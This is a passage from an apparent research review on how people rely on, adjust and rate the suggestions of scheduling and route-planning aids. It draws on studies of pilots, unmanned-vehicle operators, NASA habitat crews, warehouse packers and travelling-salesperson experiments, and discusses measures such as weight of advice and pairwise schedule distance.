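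The sketchers were not a perfect control group, because they lacked the search tool as well as the suggestions. Comparing the automatic and request groups isolates the effect of showing a route before anyone asks for it, and the differences between them are small: 9 against 9, 10 against 9, 4 against 3 and 7 against 5. Much of the aid's influence may have come from giving pilots a finished route, whether or not they asked for it, because this spared them the work that made the sketchers examine the storm. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) draws a similar distinction for newer cockpit aids. A recommendation pushes pilots to reason backwards from a proposed decision, whereas continuous information about their surroundings is meant to help them reason forwards to one.

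A companion report with almost the same title, *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, describes an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, consider the pilots and dispatchers together. They conclude that a suggestion that arrives early in someone's own evaluation of a problem can change how that person assesses the situation and judges the alternatives. The usual safeguard of giving a human the final say is therefore weaker than it sounds, because the aid has already affected what that person looks at when trying to catch its mistakes.

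### Truck routes and anchoring

If people knew when to distrust an aid, they might be able to correct for its influence. Frame, Armstrong and Schlessman tested this in *Decision Support Systems for Route Planning* (2022) with 247 online participants, who assigned delivery trucks to regions of a map to earn as much revenue as possible. Long-haul trucks could cover up to three adjoining regions and short-haul trucks up to two. Each participant worked through four maps, each with a plan from a different simulated "bot", and could revise the plan before rating their trust in that bot. The plans earned 100%, 80%, 60% or 40% of the best possible score (optimality gaps of 0%, 20%, 40% and 60%). The researchers designed the flawed plans to look plausible but contain problems that a careful novice could find and fix.

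Participants trusted the perfect bot significantly more than the worst one, and their trust rankings broadly followed the bots' accuracy. Yet their own plans were significantly worse with any of the three flawed bots than with the perfect one. Frame and colleagues suggest that participants may have anchored on the bots' incorrect assignments, even when they had noticed that something was wrong.

Trust rose with the bot's accuracy, but accuracy explained only 1.5% to 6.5% of the variation in trust, depending on the map. Trust was far from calibrated, so the experiment does not show that people who know exactly how bad a plan is will still be influenced by it.

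The fall in performance also has a simpler explanation. Suppose everyone would score 75% alone. If a quarter of participants approve the perfect bot's plan and the rest plan for themselves, the average is about 81%. If everyone discards a flawed bot's plan, the average is 75%. Performance falls by about six points without anyone anchoring on the bot's plan. To rule this out, Frame and colleagues would have needed a group that planned without a bot. If that group had done better than people who received the 40% plan, the bad plan must have done some harm.

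The link between the bot's accuracy and the participant's performance was significant on the first two maps but had disappeared by the last two. Trust in the bots also declined over the session, so participants may have learned to plan more independently. Participants who said they were familiar with algorithms trusted the bots more (r = 0.25) and made worse plans (r = −0.34). Frame and colleagues suspect misplaced trust, but careless participants may have been more likely to overstate their expertise, which would produce a similar pattern.

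### Planning first and revising afterwards

The other way to find out what someone would have done alone is to ask before they see the suggestion. Psychologists call this arrangement a judge-advisor system, and it is one of the most common designs in research on advice. The participant, or judge, makes an initial estimate of some quantity. They then see an estimate from an advisor, which may be a person, a group or an algorithm, and give a final estimate. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) gives the usual measure of how much the advice moved them:

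weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advisor's estimate − initial estimate)

A weight of 0 means the judge ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. In an example from *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022), a judge starts at 150, receives advice of 163 and settles on 155. The judge has moved 5 of the 13 units towards the advice, so the weight is 0.38.

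Average weights on advice are commonly between 0.2 and 0.3, but the average may not match any individual's weight. If seven people ignore the advice and three adopt it completely, the mean is 0.3. Himmelstein and Budescu therefore model advice-taking in two stages. People first decline, adopt or compromise, and only those who compromise choose a weight between 0 and 1. The distinction is especially useful for planning aids, because an "approve" button makes adopting a whole schedule much easier than compromising.

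The formula also works poorly when the initial estimate is close to the advice. A judge who starts at 162, sees 163 and ends at 164 gets a weight of 2. If the judge starts at 163, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined, so the formula cannot measure the advice's influence on people who already agreed with it.

Researchers also have to decide how to combine weights from several rounds. Suppose someone starts 10 units from the advice in one round and moves 5 towards it, then starts 100 units away in another and moves 10. The weights on the advice are 0.5 and 0.1, which average 0.3. A least-squares fit of a single weight to both rounds gives about 0.1, because the round with the larger gap counts for more. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), which studies forecasts made with AI advice, reports this kind of pooled weight and uses the averaged measure as an alternative.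 When participants saw recommendations from two AI systems, about a third of the pooled weight stayed on their initial forecast. That leaves far more weight on the advice than the 0.2 to 0.3 typical of earlier research, but the figures are hard to compare directly because the study used two sources of advice and a different calculation.

### Measuring the distance between schedules

Schedules are not numbers, so applying this idea to them requires a way to measure how far apart two schedules are. One option is to count the pairs of jobs that appear in a different order, which statisticians call the Kendall tau distance. The version below is an illustration, not an established measure of reliance:

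share of distance closed = (pairs that differed at first − pairs that differ at the end) / pairs that differed at first

Suppose the supervisor first plans A-B-C and the aid suggests B-C-A. Both schedules run B before C, but the aid runs both of these jobs before A, so two pairs are in a different order. If the supervisor settles on B-A-C, only A and C are still in a different order, and the supervisor has closed half of the distance to the suggestion. The table shows the result for every possible final schedule, with the scores from the three-job example, where lower is better.

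| Final schedule | Pairs that differ from the suggestion | Distance closed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-C-A | 0 | 100% | 17 |
| B-A-C | 1 | 50% | 18 |
| C-B-A | 1 | 50% | 24 |
| A-B-C | 2 | 0% | 23 |
| C-A-B | 2 | 0% | 29 |
| A-C-B | 3 | −50% | 30 |

The two schedules at 50% come from different decisions. A supervisor who chooses B-A-C has taken one of the aid's two changes. One who chooses C-B-A has taken both, then swapped B and C, a pair on which they and the aid had agreed. That extra swap makes the schedule worse than the supervisor's original plan. A supervisor who chooses C-A-B has taken one of the aid's changes and added one of their own, but the index is the same as if they had ignored the suggestion. It would be more informative to report both the number of disputed pairs that the supervisor changed to the aid's order and the number of agreed pairs that they changed.

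Random edits can also look like influence. Someone who started with A-B-C and then shuffled the three jobs at random would close 25% of the distance to the suggestion on average. Real planners instead notice their own mistakes on a second look, and correcting them may bring the plan closer to a good suggestion they ignored. A plan-first experiment therefore also needs a control group that makes a plan, looks at it again and finalises it without seeing a suggestion.

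Counting pairs also weights every pair equally, whether swapping it adds a minute or causes a missed delivery, and ignores start times and the choice of machine. If A-B-C and B-C-A were the only feasible schedules, the supervisor could not move halfway between them, so an index of 0% or 100% would reflect the factory's constraints as much as the supervisor's choice.

### The cost of planning first

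The main objection to the plan-first design is that making a plan first changes how people treat a suggestion. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists who used an AI tool to look for abnormalities in X-rays. Those who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. They also found its advice less useful and, when they disagreed with it, were less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

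Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, found that people tended to give their own opinion more weight than an advisor's, and Yaniv (2012) argues that having a prior opinion biases how people weigh the opinions of others. A person who has spent twenty minutes on a roster may also be reluctant to throw it away. Plan-first experiments therefore probably underestimate how much people rely on an aid that shows its suggestion immediately, as most planning software does.

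The change in behaviour doesn't necessarily make the final decisions worse. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalyses another experiment led by Fogliato, in which online participants judged how likely defendants were to be arrested again. Some saw the AI's recommendation with the question, and others made a prediction first and then revised it. The two groups' absolute performance was similar, but those who predicted first did better relative to what a rational decision-maker could have achieved in each condition.

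Time is a bigger problem for schedules than for X-rays or risk scores. A risk estimate takes seconds, but a ward manager could need hours to draft a roster of 300 shifts, and the aid is there to avoid that work. Even the pilots' four-flight exercise was laborious without suggestions. On the Cheyenne flight, two sketchers each made six attempts at a route before drawing the one they chose. In a real cockpit, that could take time the crew needs for other tasks.

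Researchers can reduce the burden by asking for a first plan on only a small random sample of problems, or for only part of a plan, such as which side of a storm to pass. But a partial plan misses some kinds of influence. On the flight from Portland, it would have shown that everyone wanted to go north, but not that the sketchers stayed farther from the storm. With a control group, nobody has to plan the same schedule twice, but the people in that group still have to plan by hand, and a workplace may not accept worse schedules for the sake of a measurement.

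A study can also combine the two designs to check one against the other. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), another experiment on predicting defendants' risk, includes one group that received no advice and another that updated its initial predictions. For a planning aid, a researcher could add a third group that sees the suggestion from the start. Comparing that group with people who planned alone shows the aid's influence in ordinary use, and comparing it with people who planned before seeing the suggestion shows how much planning first changed the result.

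## Changing the schedule or asking for a change

Researchers can learn more from an edited schedule than from an approved one, because the edit shows which part of the aid's plan the person would not accept. They still have to work out why the person made the change. A supervisor who moves job A ahead of job C may have remembered an urgent customer, or may dislike following instructions from software.

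### Frequency, size and effect on the score

Researchers can measure how often people adjust schedules, how much they change, and how the changes affect the score. They can count both direct edits and requests that the aid carries out, such as "finish job A by noon".

In the earlier example of ten suggested schedules, the supervisor approved five unchanged, edited three and left two unanswered. The adjustment rate is 30%, which a researcher couldn't calculate from the acceptance rate alone because some schedules went unanswered. The supervisor changed four assignments in total, an average of 1.3 per edited schedule and 0.4 per suggested schedule. The first average describes the size of a typical edit, while the second also depends on how often the supervisor edited schedules.

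The measured size of an adjustment depends on whether the researcher counts the supervisor's actions or the changes to the schedule. If the supervisor drags job A forward and then puts it back, the log contains two actions but the schedule is the same as before. One request can also rearrange much of a schedule if the aid replans around it. Suppose the aid suggests B-C-A and the supervisor asks it to finish job A by hour 2. Job A has to go first, and the best remaining order is A-B-C. That request reverses two of the three pairwise orderings, whereas swapping A and C by hand reverses only one. A researcher who compared the final schedules with the suggested one would find twice as much change after the request as after the swap, although the supervisor took one action in each case.

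The effect on the score is the simplest to calculate:

change in score = (score after the adjustment − score before it) / score before it

If the suggested schedule is optimal, this is the same as the optimality gap, so changing B-C-A to B-A-C in the three-job example is a loss of 5.9%. If the aid had stopped its search early and suggested C-B-A, with a score of 24, a supervisor who swapped B and C would improve the score to 17, a gain of 29%. Researchers who test an aid that always finds the best schedule by its own formula will only see human edits worsen the score or leave it the same, however sensible the edits are.

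### When a better schedule gets a worse score

An aid with the wrong weights can count a good adjustment as a loss, as with the customer deadline that nobody entered. Suppose job A's weight should be 2 because its customer loses money with every hour of delay, but the aid still has it as 1. With the correct weight, B-C-A scores 3 × 1 + 2 × 4 + 2 × 6 = 23, and B-A-C scores 3 × 1 + 2 × 3 + 2 × 6 = 21, which is the best possible score. A planner who knows the correct weight and swaps A and C therefore improves the schedule, but the aid's formula records a loss because its score rises from 17 to 18.

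The planner doesn't need to know the exact weight to make the right change. If A's weight is w, B-C-A scores 11 + 6w and B-A-C scores 15 + 3w. The two are equal when w is 4/3, so the swap helps whenever A matters more than a third more than the aid assumes. A researcher can infer from the swap that the planner puts A's weight above 4/3 only if the planner was trying to minimise the same kind of weighted delay and did so correctly, since a planner who misread the chart could have made the same swap.

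To separate the two, a researcher needs to know what the planner knew. In a laboratory, the researcher can give participants a fact that the aid lacks and then score their schedules with that fact included. In a workplace, the researcher can ask for the reason when someone makes the edit, add the missing fact to the aid and rerun it. If the aid now suggests B-A-C, the new fact is enough to justify the swap. If it suggests something else, the planner may have been right about the fact but not have found the best schedule. With A's weight at 7, for instance, the swap improves the true score from 53 to 36, but A-B-C would have scored 35.

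### What an adjustment can mean

A missing fact is only one reason to change a schedule. The table lists others, with an example of each and a pattern in the data that would make that reason more likely.

| Reason | Example | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing an error | The aid puts two jobs on the machine at once, and the supervisor separates them | The suggested schedule breaks a stated constraint |
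| Adding a missing fact | The supervisor knows that job A's weight is 2 | The aid makes the same change once someone enters the fact |
| Expressing a preference | The supervisor likes to run the shortest jobs first | The person makes the same kind of change on many days |
| Exploring an alternative | The supervisor moves C to the front, looks at the score and moves it back | The person undoes the edit or cancels it |
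| Wanting control | The supervisor changes something in every schedule | Edits continue at the same rate when the schedules get better |
| Distrust | After a bad week, the supervisor rebuilds every schedule by hand | Edits increase after the aid makes a mistake, even when later schedules are as good as before |
| Recording events | Job C overruns, so the supervisor enters a later start for job A | The edit comes after the event |

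The same edit can fit several rows. Running the shortest jobs first also produces B-A-C, so a supervisor who makes the swap that corrects A's weight could equally be doing it out of habit. An edit can also have more than one reason. A supervisor who distrusts the aid may check its schedules more closely, find a real error and correct it. That edit reflects both distrust and good judgement, so recording it under only one heading leaves out the other reason.

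Some adjustments even suggest reliance. A ward manager who changes 3 shifts in a roster of 300 has probably decided to use the other 297.

### Testing and steering plans in OPS-USERS

Several experiments have recorded different kinds of adjustment separately using OPS-USERS, a simulator in which one person supervises four unmanned vehicles. Two aircraft and a boat search for and track moving targets, and an armed aircraft destroys the hostile ones. The planning aid suggests tasks for the vehicles. Once the operator approves the list, the vehicles divide the tasks by auction. Each vehicle bids according to how much a task would improve its own plan's score, and the highest bidder gets the task.

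When the aid finds a plan that scores sufficiently better than the current one, a button flashes. The operator can also press it at any other time. It opens a screen that compares the current schedule, the suggested one and a working copy, and gives the operator up to four options:

- Accept the schedule.
- Test a "what-if" assignment by dragging in a task that the aid left out. The aid then tries to build a new schedule around that task, and the task pops back out if there aren't enough vehicles, time or fuel.
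- Change the objective function by choosing which goals matter most, such as covering a large area, tracking known targets or saving fuel.
- Cancel and keep the current schedule.

An operator can look at the result of a what-if assignment and cancel it, so the assignment does not yet change the plan. Operators can also ask for a change without opening this screen, by marking an area on the map for the vehicles to search. A researcher who looked only at edits to suggested schedules would miss those requests.

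In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues (2012) had 30 people each run two 20-minute missions. Ten had a fixed objective function, ten could choose one priority at a time, and ten could select any combination of five priorities. The instructions stayed the same in one mission and changed every five minutes in the other.

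Operators who could choose only one priority changed the objective function an average of 28.3 times per mission, compared with 12.4 times for those who could combine priorities. They made at least one such change in 66.8% of their visits to the comparison screen, compared with 35.5% for the other group. The groups did not differ significantly in overall mission performance or in how satisfied they were with the aid's plans, so the more frequent changes do not necessarily mean that the first group trusted the aid less.

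A simpler explanation is that the number of adjustments partly reflected how awkward the controls made it to express a goal. At one point, the instructions told operators to track all targets closely, then to save fuel, then to destroy hostile targets. Operators who could combine priorities could select all three at once, but those limited to one had to keep switching, and four of the ten people in that group complained in writing about the restriction.

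The operators who could combine priorities rated their own performance and confidence highest, although they achieved about the same results as the others. But one of them wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things." An operator who feels this way might change the objective function many times without believing that any of the settings described the mission's real goals, so researchers shouldn't treat the chosen weights as a direct statement of preference.

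In *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*, Clare (2013) divided the same 60 missions into two-minute intervals. At the start, operators tested a what-if assignment with 17% of the schedules that the aid proposed. After about five minutes, the share had risen to roughly 33%, where it stayed, a change that an average for the whole mission would not show.

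The increase could mean that operators became less willing to accept the aid's plans unchanged, but other things changed too. Operators were busy about 60% of the time at the start of the mission and only 30% by the end, so they had more time to experiment. They were also getting used to the controls. And as the vehicles found more targets, there may have been more unassigned tasks to drag into the plan. To isolate trust, a researcher would have to compare how operators treated similar schedules, with similar numbers of unassigned tasks, when they were equally busy.

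Clare also compared the 11 missions that covered the most area with the 26 that covered the least. In the high-coverage missions, operators opened the comparison screen more often, spent less time evaluating new plans and created more search tasks, but they were less satisfied with the aid's plans (p = 0.007). Across all the missions, operators who gave lower satisfaction ratings tended to create more search tasks (correlation −0.39).

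The aid planned its searches only a short distance ahead, so operators had good reason to intervene. Clare treats satisfaction as a stand-in for trust and suggests that the better operators recognised the aid's weakness sooner. That fits the data, but operators gave their ratings after the mission, so they may have learned how poor the searches were by intervening. The link between behaviour and success also depended on the measure of success. When Clare grouped missions by the number of targets found instead of the area covered, operators' behaviour did not differ significantly between the best and worst groups. A later experiment varied operators' initial trust directly.

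Complaints and intervention are more clearly connected in a search-and-rescue simulation that Clare reanalysed. Pairs of people supervised 24 robots, each of which searched a building automatically unless someone took manual control of it. People spent more time on manual control in later trials, and many said afterwards that they couldn't trust the automated searches because robots kept returning to places they had already explored. Teams with the fewest manual interventions found significantly fewer victims, but those with the most found no more than the middle group, so intervening more than the middle group did seems not to have helped.

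### Prompting people to consider a new plan

People can adjust only the plans they look at, and how often they look depends partly on how often the aid prompts them. Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) tested this in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, using an earlier version of OPS-USERS. The aid prompted operators to consider a new plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, and each operator tried all three intervals in separate ten-minute sessions. Operators could also replan whenever they liked.

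Only 9 of the 31 participants consistently looked at new plans when the aid prompted them. The researchers called them consenters because they consented to look at the plans, though they did not necessarily agree with them. The consenters changed about 30% of the aid's plans. The other 22 participants ignored the prompts or followed them only some of the time.

A researcher therefore needs separate measures of how often operators respond to prompts and how often they change the plans. Suppose two operators each receive 20 prompts. One opens all 20 plans, changes 6 and accepts 14 unchanged. The other opens 5 and accepts all 5 unchanged. The second operator has an adjustment rate of zero, but the first let the aid decide much more of the mission.

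Cummings and colleagues found that operators who ignored prompts and replanned rapidly on their own increased their workload and reduced the vehicles' performance. They also linked poor performance to negative attitudes towards unmanned aircraft, and found that people with video-game experience tended to cooperate more with the aid and perform better. These are associations, so the experiment doesn't establish that a reluctant operator would have done better by answering every prompt. People who were already struggling may have ignored prompts because they had no time for them.

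*The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* reports a further analysis of the same experiment. Cummings, How and colleagues compared the nine consenters with a "perfectly obedient" operator, who completed 27 sessions and accepted every plan immediately, usually in less than half a second.

| Outcome | Consenters compared with the obedient operator |
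|---|---|
| Area searched, prompts every 30 or 45 seconds | Up to 30% more |
| Area searched, prompts every 120 seconds | No significant difference |
| Targets found | Up to 50% more |
| Tracking of known targets | No measurable improvement |
| Hostile targets destroyed | No significant difference |

The value of human intervention evidently depended on the task. People helped decide where and when to search, but added little to tracking, which required fast and precise calculations. An adjustment rate for the whole mission would count useful guidance on searching together with interference in tasks the aid already did well.

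The comparison probably exaggerates how much an ordinary operator would add. Cummings and colleagues used only the nine consenters, who had performed better than the other 22 participants. The obedient operator also never created search tasks, so the difference includes the benefit of directing vehicles to new areas as well as that of changing suggested plans. To isolate the benefit of changing plans, the researchers would have needed a comparison operator who created search tasks normally but accepted every plan unchanged.

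Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) report in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* that about 35% of participants in the 2010 experiment said the aid frustrated them. Their follow-up let 29 people with experience of the simulator set the interval between prompts, from 1 to 360 seconds, or switch the prompts off. Each person completed three 15-minute sessions, with starting intervals of 30, 45 and 120 seconds.

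Operators changed the interval in 62% of sessions, but the starting value still strongly influenced the intervals they used. Clare and colleagues calculated an average interval for each session, weighting each interval by how long the operator kept it. Someone who spent 5 minutes at 30 seconds and 10 minutes at 90 seconds would have an average of 70 seconds. The median averages were 30, 45 and 93 seconds for the three starting values. The starting value would have mattered much less if operators had chosen intervals purely by how often they wanted prompts. Sessions that began with more frequent prompts also had significantly worse performance.

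### When the aid proposes the edits

In some software, a person makes the plan and the aid suggests changes. NASA is developing such tools for crews on distant missions, who will have to plan more of their own work because messages to and from Earth take too long. *Crew Autonomy Through Self-Scheduling* (Marquez, 2025) describes two aids in NASA's Playbook scheduling software. When a schedule breaks a constraint, Suggested Fixes propose an edit that would correct it. No-Go Zones highlight times when the crew shouldn't schedule an activity.

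NASA tested the aids in HERA, a habitat on Earth where volunteers live and work as if they were on a space mission. *Validation of Self-Scheduling Countermeasures in NASA's HERA Campaign 6* (Karasinski, Shelat and Marquez, 2025) reports an experiment in which 16 crew members on four simulated missions used Playbook to schedule a day's work for the whole crew. The half who had scheduling aids finished 20% faster and committed 33% fewer violations than the others, but neither difference was statistically significant.

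With eight people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a useful improvement, and the improvement it did find could be due to chance. It compared having aids with having none, so it doesn't isolate the effect of Suggested Fixes. A follow-up campaign doubled the self-scheduling days from four to eight. A paper from that campaign, *Analog Astronaut Self-Scheduling in NASA's HERA Campaign 7* (2025), focuses on No-Go Zones. NASA also began a controlled laboratory experiment.

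Speed and violations measure how well the crew planned. To measure reliance on Suggested Fixes, a researcher would calculate the share of proposed edits that people accepted. This rate is hard to interpret on its own because the number of fixes the aid offers depends on the crew's own mistakes. Someone who plans a day without violations gets no suggestions and so has no acceptance rate, while someone who makes twenty mistakes and lets the aid repair them all has a rate of 100%. A person who understands the problem from a suggested fix and repairs it another way has used the aid's warning but rejected its solution.

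Crews also changed schedules without being asked. In Campaign 6, they scheduled about a quarter of their flexible activities themselves, according to preliminary figures from Marquez. Slides by Marquez (2025) show that crew members used the software to keep the timeline up to date with what was happening, for example by postponing an activity that was due to begin.

In *Argumentation for Explainable Workforce Optimisation*, Leigh, Letsios and colleagues (2025) asked 28 employees of Terranova, an Italian software company, to revise schedules that already contained problems. The schedules assigned jobs at different places to workers with different skills and equipment. Participants revised half of the schedules by hand and half with a tool that suggested and explained changes.

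The tool treats each possible assignment of a job to a worker as an argument, and conflicts between assignments as attacks. It can use the pattern of attacks to identify a job that lacks a qualified worker, or a move or swap that would reduce the load on the busiest worker. The user can then choose from the suggested changes.

Participants got 74% of answers right with the tool and 54% by hand. The median time per question fell from 368 seconds to 71. Each person worked both with and without the tool, so differences in ability between two groups can't explain these large improvements. But the percentages exclude skipped questions, and in one of the four groups only half the participants reached the end.

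A revised schedule counted as correct if it passed the tool's own checks, which test whether moving one job or swapping two would improve the schedule. Passing those checks doesn't guarantee that a schedule is optimal, and people sometimes found better schedules by hand than the tool first suggested. In one question where the tool recommended a suboptimal schedule, every respondent gave a completion time that was optimal by the tool's standards.

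One sample question shows how an edit can improve a schedule without making it optimal. Worker 1 visits job B at map position (5, 5), while worker 2 visits C at (0, 7), D at (3, 2) and A at (6, 2). Leigh and colleagues give moving C to worker 1 as a correct answer. If both workers start and finish at (0, 0) and only distance matters, that move shortens the longer route from 22.2 to 19.5, but moving A instead would shorten it to 16.6. Unless the question also included working times, the published answer leaves an optimality gap of about 18%.

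The tool could also keep suggesting moves that didn't fix the schedule. In another question, a job needed two pieces of equipment that the schedule had given to different workers. Moving the job between those workers never solved the problem, because the user had to move one piece of equipment first. Only 29% of participants produced a correct schedule. A log would contain a series of accepted suggestions, which might look like strong reliance even though the user was making no progress.

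People may also want to make changes themselves, even when doing so slows them down. Huh, Pollack and colleagues (2010), in *Incorporating user control in automated interactive scheduling systems*, tested a prototype for scheduling patients at a clinic. They varied the number of patients and how much of the scheduling users controlled. Full control became less efficient as the problems grew, but participants still preferred it.

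That preference can lead people to adjust a schedule even when they have no complaint about it. A case manager who has to explain appointments to patients may want to make the decisions personally, or may feel responsible for details the aid doesn't consider. Such a person's edits therefore don't always show that they expect the aid to perform badly.

### Do overrides help in practice?

In workplaces, adjustments have consequences that a laboratory score may leave out, such as how long a task takes. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, studied packing at warehouses of the Chinese company Alibaba. Workers received instructions from an algorithm on which items to put in which box, and in what order. They departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, which increased packing time. In slides summarising the study, Imdahl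 puts the increase at 50% and adds that about three-quarters of box switches were to a larger box.

Despite these figures, the workers may have been right to switch. The algorithm concentrated on filling the boxes efficiently, and awkwardly shaped items probably take longer to pack in any box, so part of the extra time may come from the items themselves. Sun and colleagues distinguish between information deviations, in which workers know something that leads to a better solution, and complexity deviations, in which they are unable or unwilling to follow the instructions exactly.

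They then built an algorithm that predicted when a worker was likely to switch to a larger box and adjusted its instructions for those packages in advance. In a large field experiment, Alibaba randomly assigned orders to the new algorithm or the old one. Among the packages it targeted, the new algorithm reduced the rate of switching to a larger box from 29.5% to 23.8% and the average packing time by 4.5%.

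Switching fell by about a fifth because the algorithm's instructions had moved closer to what the workers were going to do anyway. Nobody had to persuade them to trust it more. A manager who used the override rate to monitor trust would probably have mistaken the fall for a rise in trust. The experiment is good evidence that past adjustments can help to improve an aid, but weaker evidence about the value of overrides, because the researchers randomised the algorithm and not the workers' freedom to depart from it.

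People can also make adjustments when an aid has suggested nothing. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a study of a system that recommends stock orders to shop managers, found that managers postponed orders when the system recommended them and rushed to place orders when it did not. They also changed the recommended quantities. A researcher who examined only changes to recommended orders would miss the additional ones. The same would happen with a factory schedule if a supervisor kept every suggested job but added another.

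*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* used data from a large retailer and found that managers could improve on a model's forecasts by overriding it selectively when there was little historical data or conditions were very uncertain. Their changes could make the forecasts worse when they were under pressure from other people or had incentives that conflicted with accuracy. Forecasts are simpler than schedules, but the same conditions plausibly affect whether changing a schedule helps. For example, a supervisor may improve a schedule by adjusting it for a new customer whose jobs the aid has never handled, but may make it worse by moving a job forward because its sales manager is pressing for it.

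Comparing edited schedules with unedited ones can make overrides look harmful even if every change was an improvement, because people tend to edit the difficult cases. A workplace could instead take a random sample of edited schedules and run the aid's original version of each, after checking that it was feasible and safe. Supervisors would have to agree to this, and some might stop editing carefully if they knew the aid's version could be used anyway. Simulating both versions avoids that problem, but the simulation must include whatever the supervisor knew that the aid did not.

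## Rating how optimal a schedule seems

Researchers can ask people to rate how optimal an aid's schedule seems, often on a scale from 1 to 7. Edits show what a person wanted instead, but not how good they thought the aid's version was. Ratings are quick to collect, and people can give them for schedules they approved, changed or never used.

### Four questions that one rating can merge

A question such as "How good is this schedule?" leaves people to decide what "good" means. They may consider whether the schedule is feasible, whether it scores best on the aid's objective function, whether it is best for their own goals, or whether they are satisfied with it. A researcher can ask about each separately, with wordings such as the following.

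| What the researcher wants to know | Sample wording | How to check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the schedule feasible? | "Does this schedule break any of the listed rules? If so, which?" | Test the schedule against the constraints |
| Is it the best by the aid's objective function? | "By the scoring formula above, how much worse is this schedule than the best possible one, in per cent?" | Calculate the optimality gap |
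| Is it the best for the user's own goals? | "Considering everything you want from today's schedule, would a different one be better? Which?" | Score both schedules with the user's goals included |
| Is the user satisfied? | "I am satisfied with this schedule" (1 = strongly disagree, 7 = strongly agree) | None, because only the user knows |

The supervisor in the three-job example knows about a customer's deadline for job A that nobody has entered. They could correctly answer that B-C-A breaks no listed rule and has an optimality gap of 0%, but also that B-A-C would be better and that they are dissatisfied. If they had to give a single rating, they might choose 4 out of 7. A supervisor with no such customer might also choose 4 because they wrongly suspect that another order would score better, so a single rating can't distinguish a mistake about the schedule from knowledge of a missing deadline.

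Researchers should also state the objective function in the question. Many people use "optimal" to mean "very good", so someone who calls a schedule optimal when it has a gap of 5.9% may not have misjudged it. Satisfaction also differs from perceived optimality, since a busy person can be happy with a schedule they know is not the best.

### What people can see in a schedule

People can often see a broken constraint, such as two jobs overlapping on one machine. They may overlook it in a long schedule, but they can recognise it when they look at that part of the schedule.

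An idle gap is just as visible but harder to interpret. Suppose a machine is free now and a five-hour job with weight 1 is waiting. A one-hour job with weight 10 will arrive in an hour, and the machine can't interrupt a job once it has started. Starting the long job immediately gives a score of 1 × 5 + 10 × 6 = 65. Leaving the machine idle for an hour and then running the short job first gives 10 × 2 + 1 × 7 = 27, which is much better. Someone who marks the second schedule down for its idle hour has correctly noticed the gap but wrongly concluded that it makes the schedule worse.

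To be sure that a schedule is optimal, a person would have to rule out every alternative, which is realistic only in very small problems. In the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest route that visits a set of points and returns to the start, ten points allow 181,440 different routes. Ormerod and Chronicle (1999) calculate in *Global perceptual processing in problem solving* that a computer checking a thousand routes a second would need about 1.9 million years to try every route through 20 points.

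Finding a better schedule proves that a schedule is not optimal, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it is optimal unless the search was complete. MacGregor (2017), in *Heuristics for Comparing the Lengths of Completed E-TSP Tours*, considers it unlikely that people could know without outside help that they had found the shortest route, except in trivial problems. Software can sometimes prove that no better solution exists, and if it tells the user this, a user who then rates the schedule as optimal is reporting that they believe the software.

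### Judging the length of a route

Although people cannot prove that a route is the shortest, they can often make a good guess. In one of Ormerod and Chronicle's experiments, 22 students had up to two seconds to decide whether each route through ten points was the shortest possible. They were almost always right about optimal routes and about routes roughly 45% longer than optimal. For routes about 15% longer, they did no better than chance.

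Even those answers were somewhat informative. The students accepted nearly all the optimal routes and about half of the 15% longer ones, so if a researcher showed them equal numbers of each, a "yes" would be right about two-thirds of the time. Smaller differences are presumably even harder to detect. In another of the experiments, the researchers counted "yes" as the correct answer for some routes that were on average 2.6% longer than optimal.

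The students seem to have judged the routes by their overall shape. When Ormerod and Chronicle asked a different group how good a figure each route made, without asking about its length, the ratings got steadily worse as the optimality gap grew. But the researchers made their problems by moving some points inwards from a rough circle, so a neat, rounded outline may have been an unusually reliable clue to a short route.

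MacGregor tested how people judge the length of routes when appearance is a poor guide. Twenty people compared pairs of routes through the same points, with lengths that differed by less than 2%. When only one route crossed itself, they judged it to be longer 66% of the time, although it was shorter in nearly every pair. When neither route crossed itself, they judged the one enclosing the smaller area to be shorter 62% of the time.

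A crossing proves that a route is not optimal, at least when only straight-line distance counts, because uncrossing the lines makes the route shorter. But a route with a crossing can still be shorter than another route without one. A person who uses crossings as a clue may therefore recognize correctly that a route isn't optimal and still choose the wrong route when asked which is better.

People are also fairly good at drawing routes themselves. According to MacGregor, their routes are typically 0% to 25% longer than the shortest possible route. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Human Cognition for Solving the Travelling Salesperson Problem* (2025) describes an experiment where participants grouped points into clusters and also drew routes through the same points. In 52% of trials, their routes followed their own clusters perfectly, which suggests that people simplify the problem by dealing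 with one group of points at a time.

This skill is less dependable when the quality of a route depends on more than visible distance. Baradaran, VanDrunen and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling perceptual and analytical processes*, gave people maps of 50 cities in two colours and added a penalty for travelling between cities of different colours. With penalties included, participants' routes were between 3% and 32% worse than optimal, and performance varied significantly more than on ordinary maps. Several people changed colour only twice per route, while one averaged 22 changes.

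Many schedules resemble the two-colour maps more than the ordinary ones. A paint shop may lose an hour whenever it changes from a dark colour to a light one, and the lengths on a chart don't show how much a late job matters. The experiments with ordinary routes therefore probably overstate how well people can judge schedules by eye.

### Testing ratings against the optimality gap

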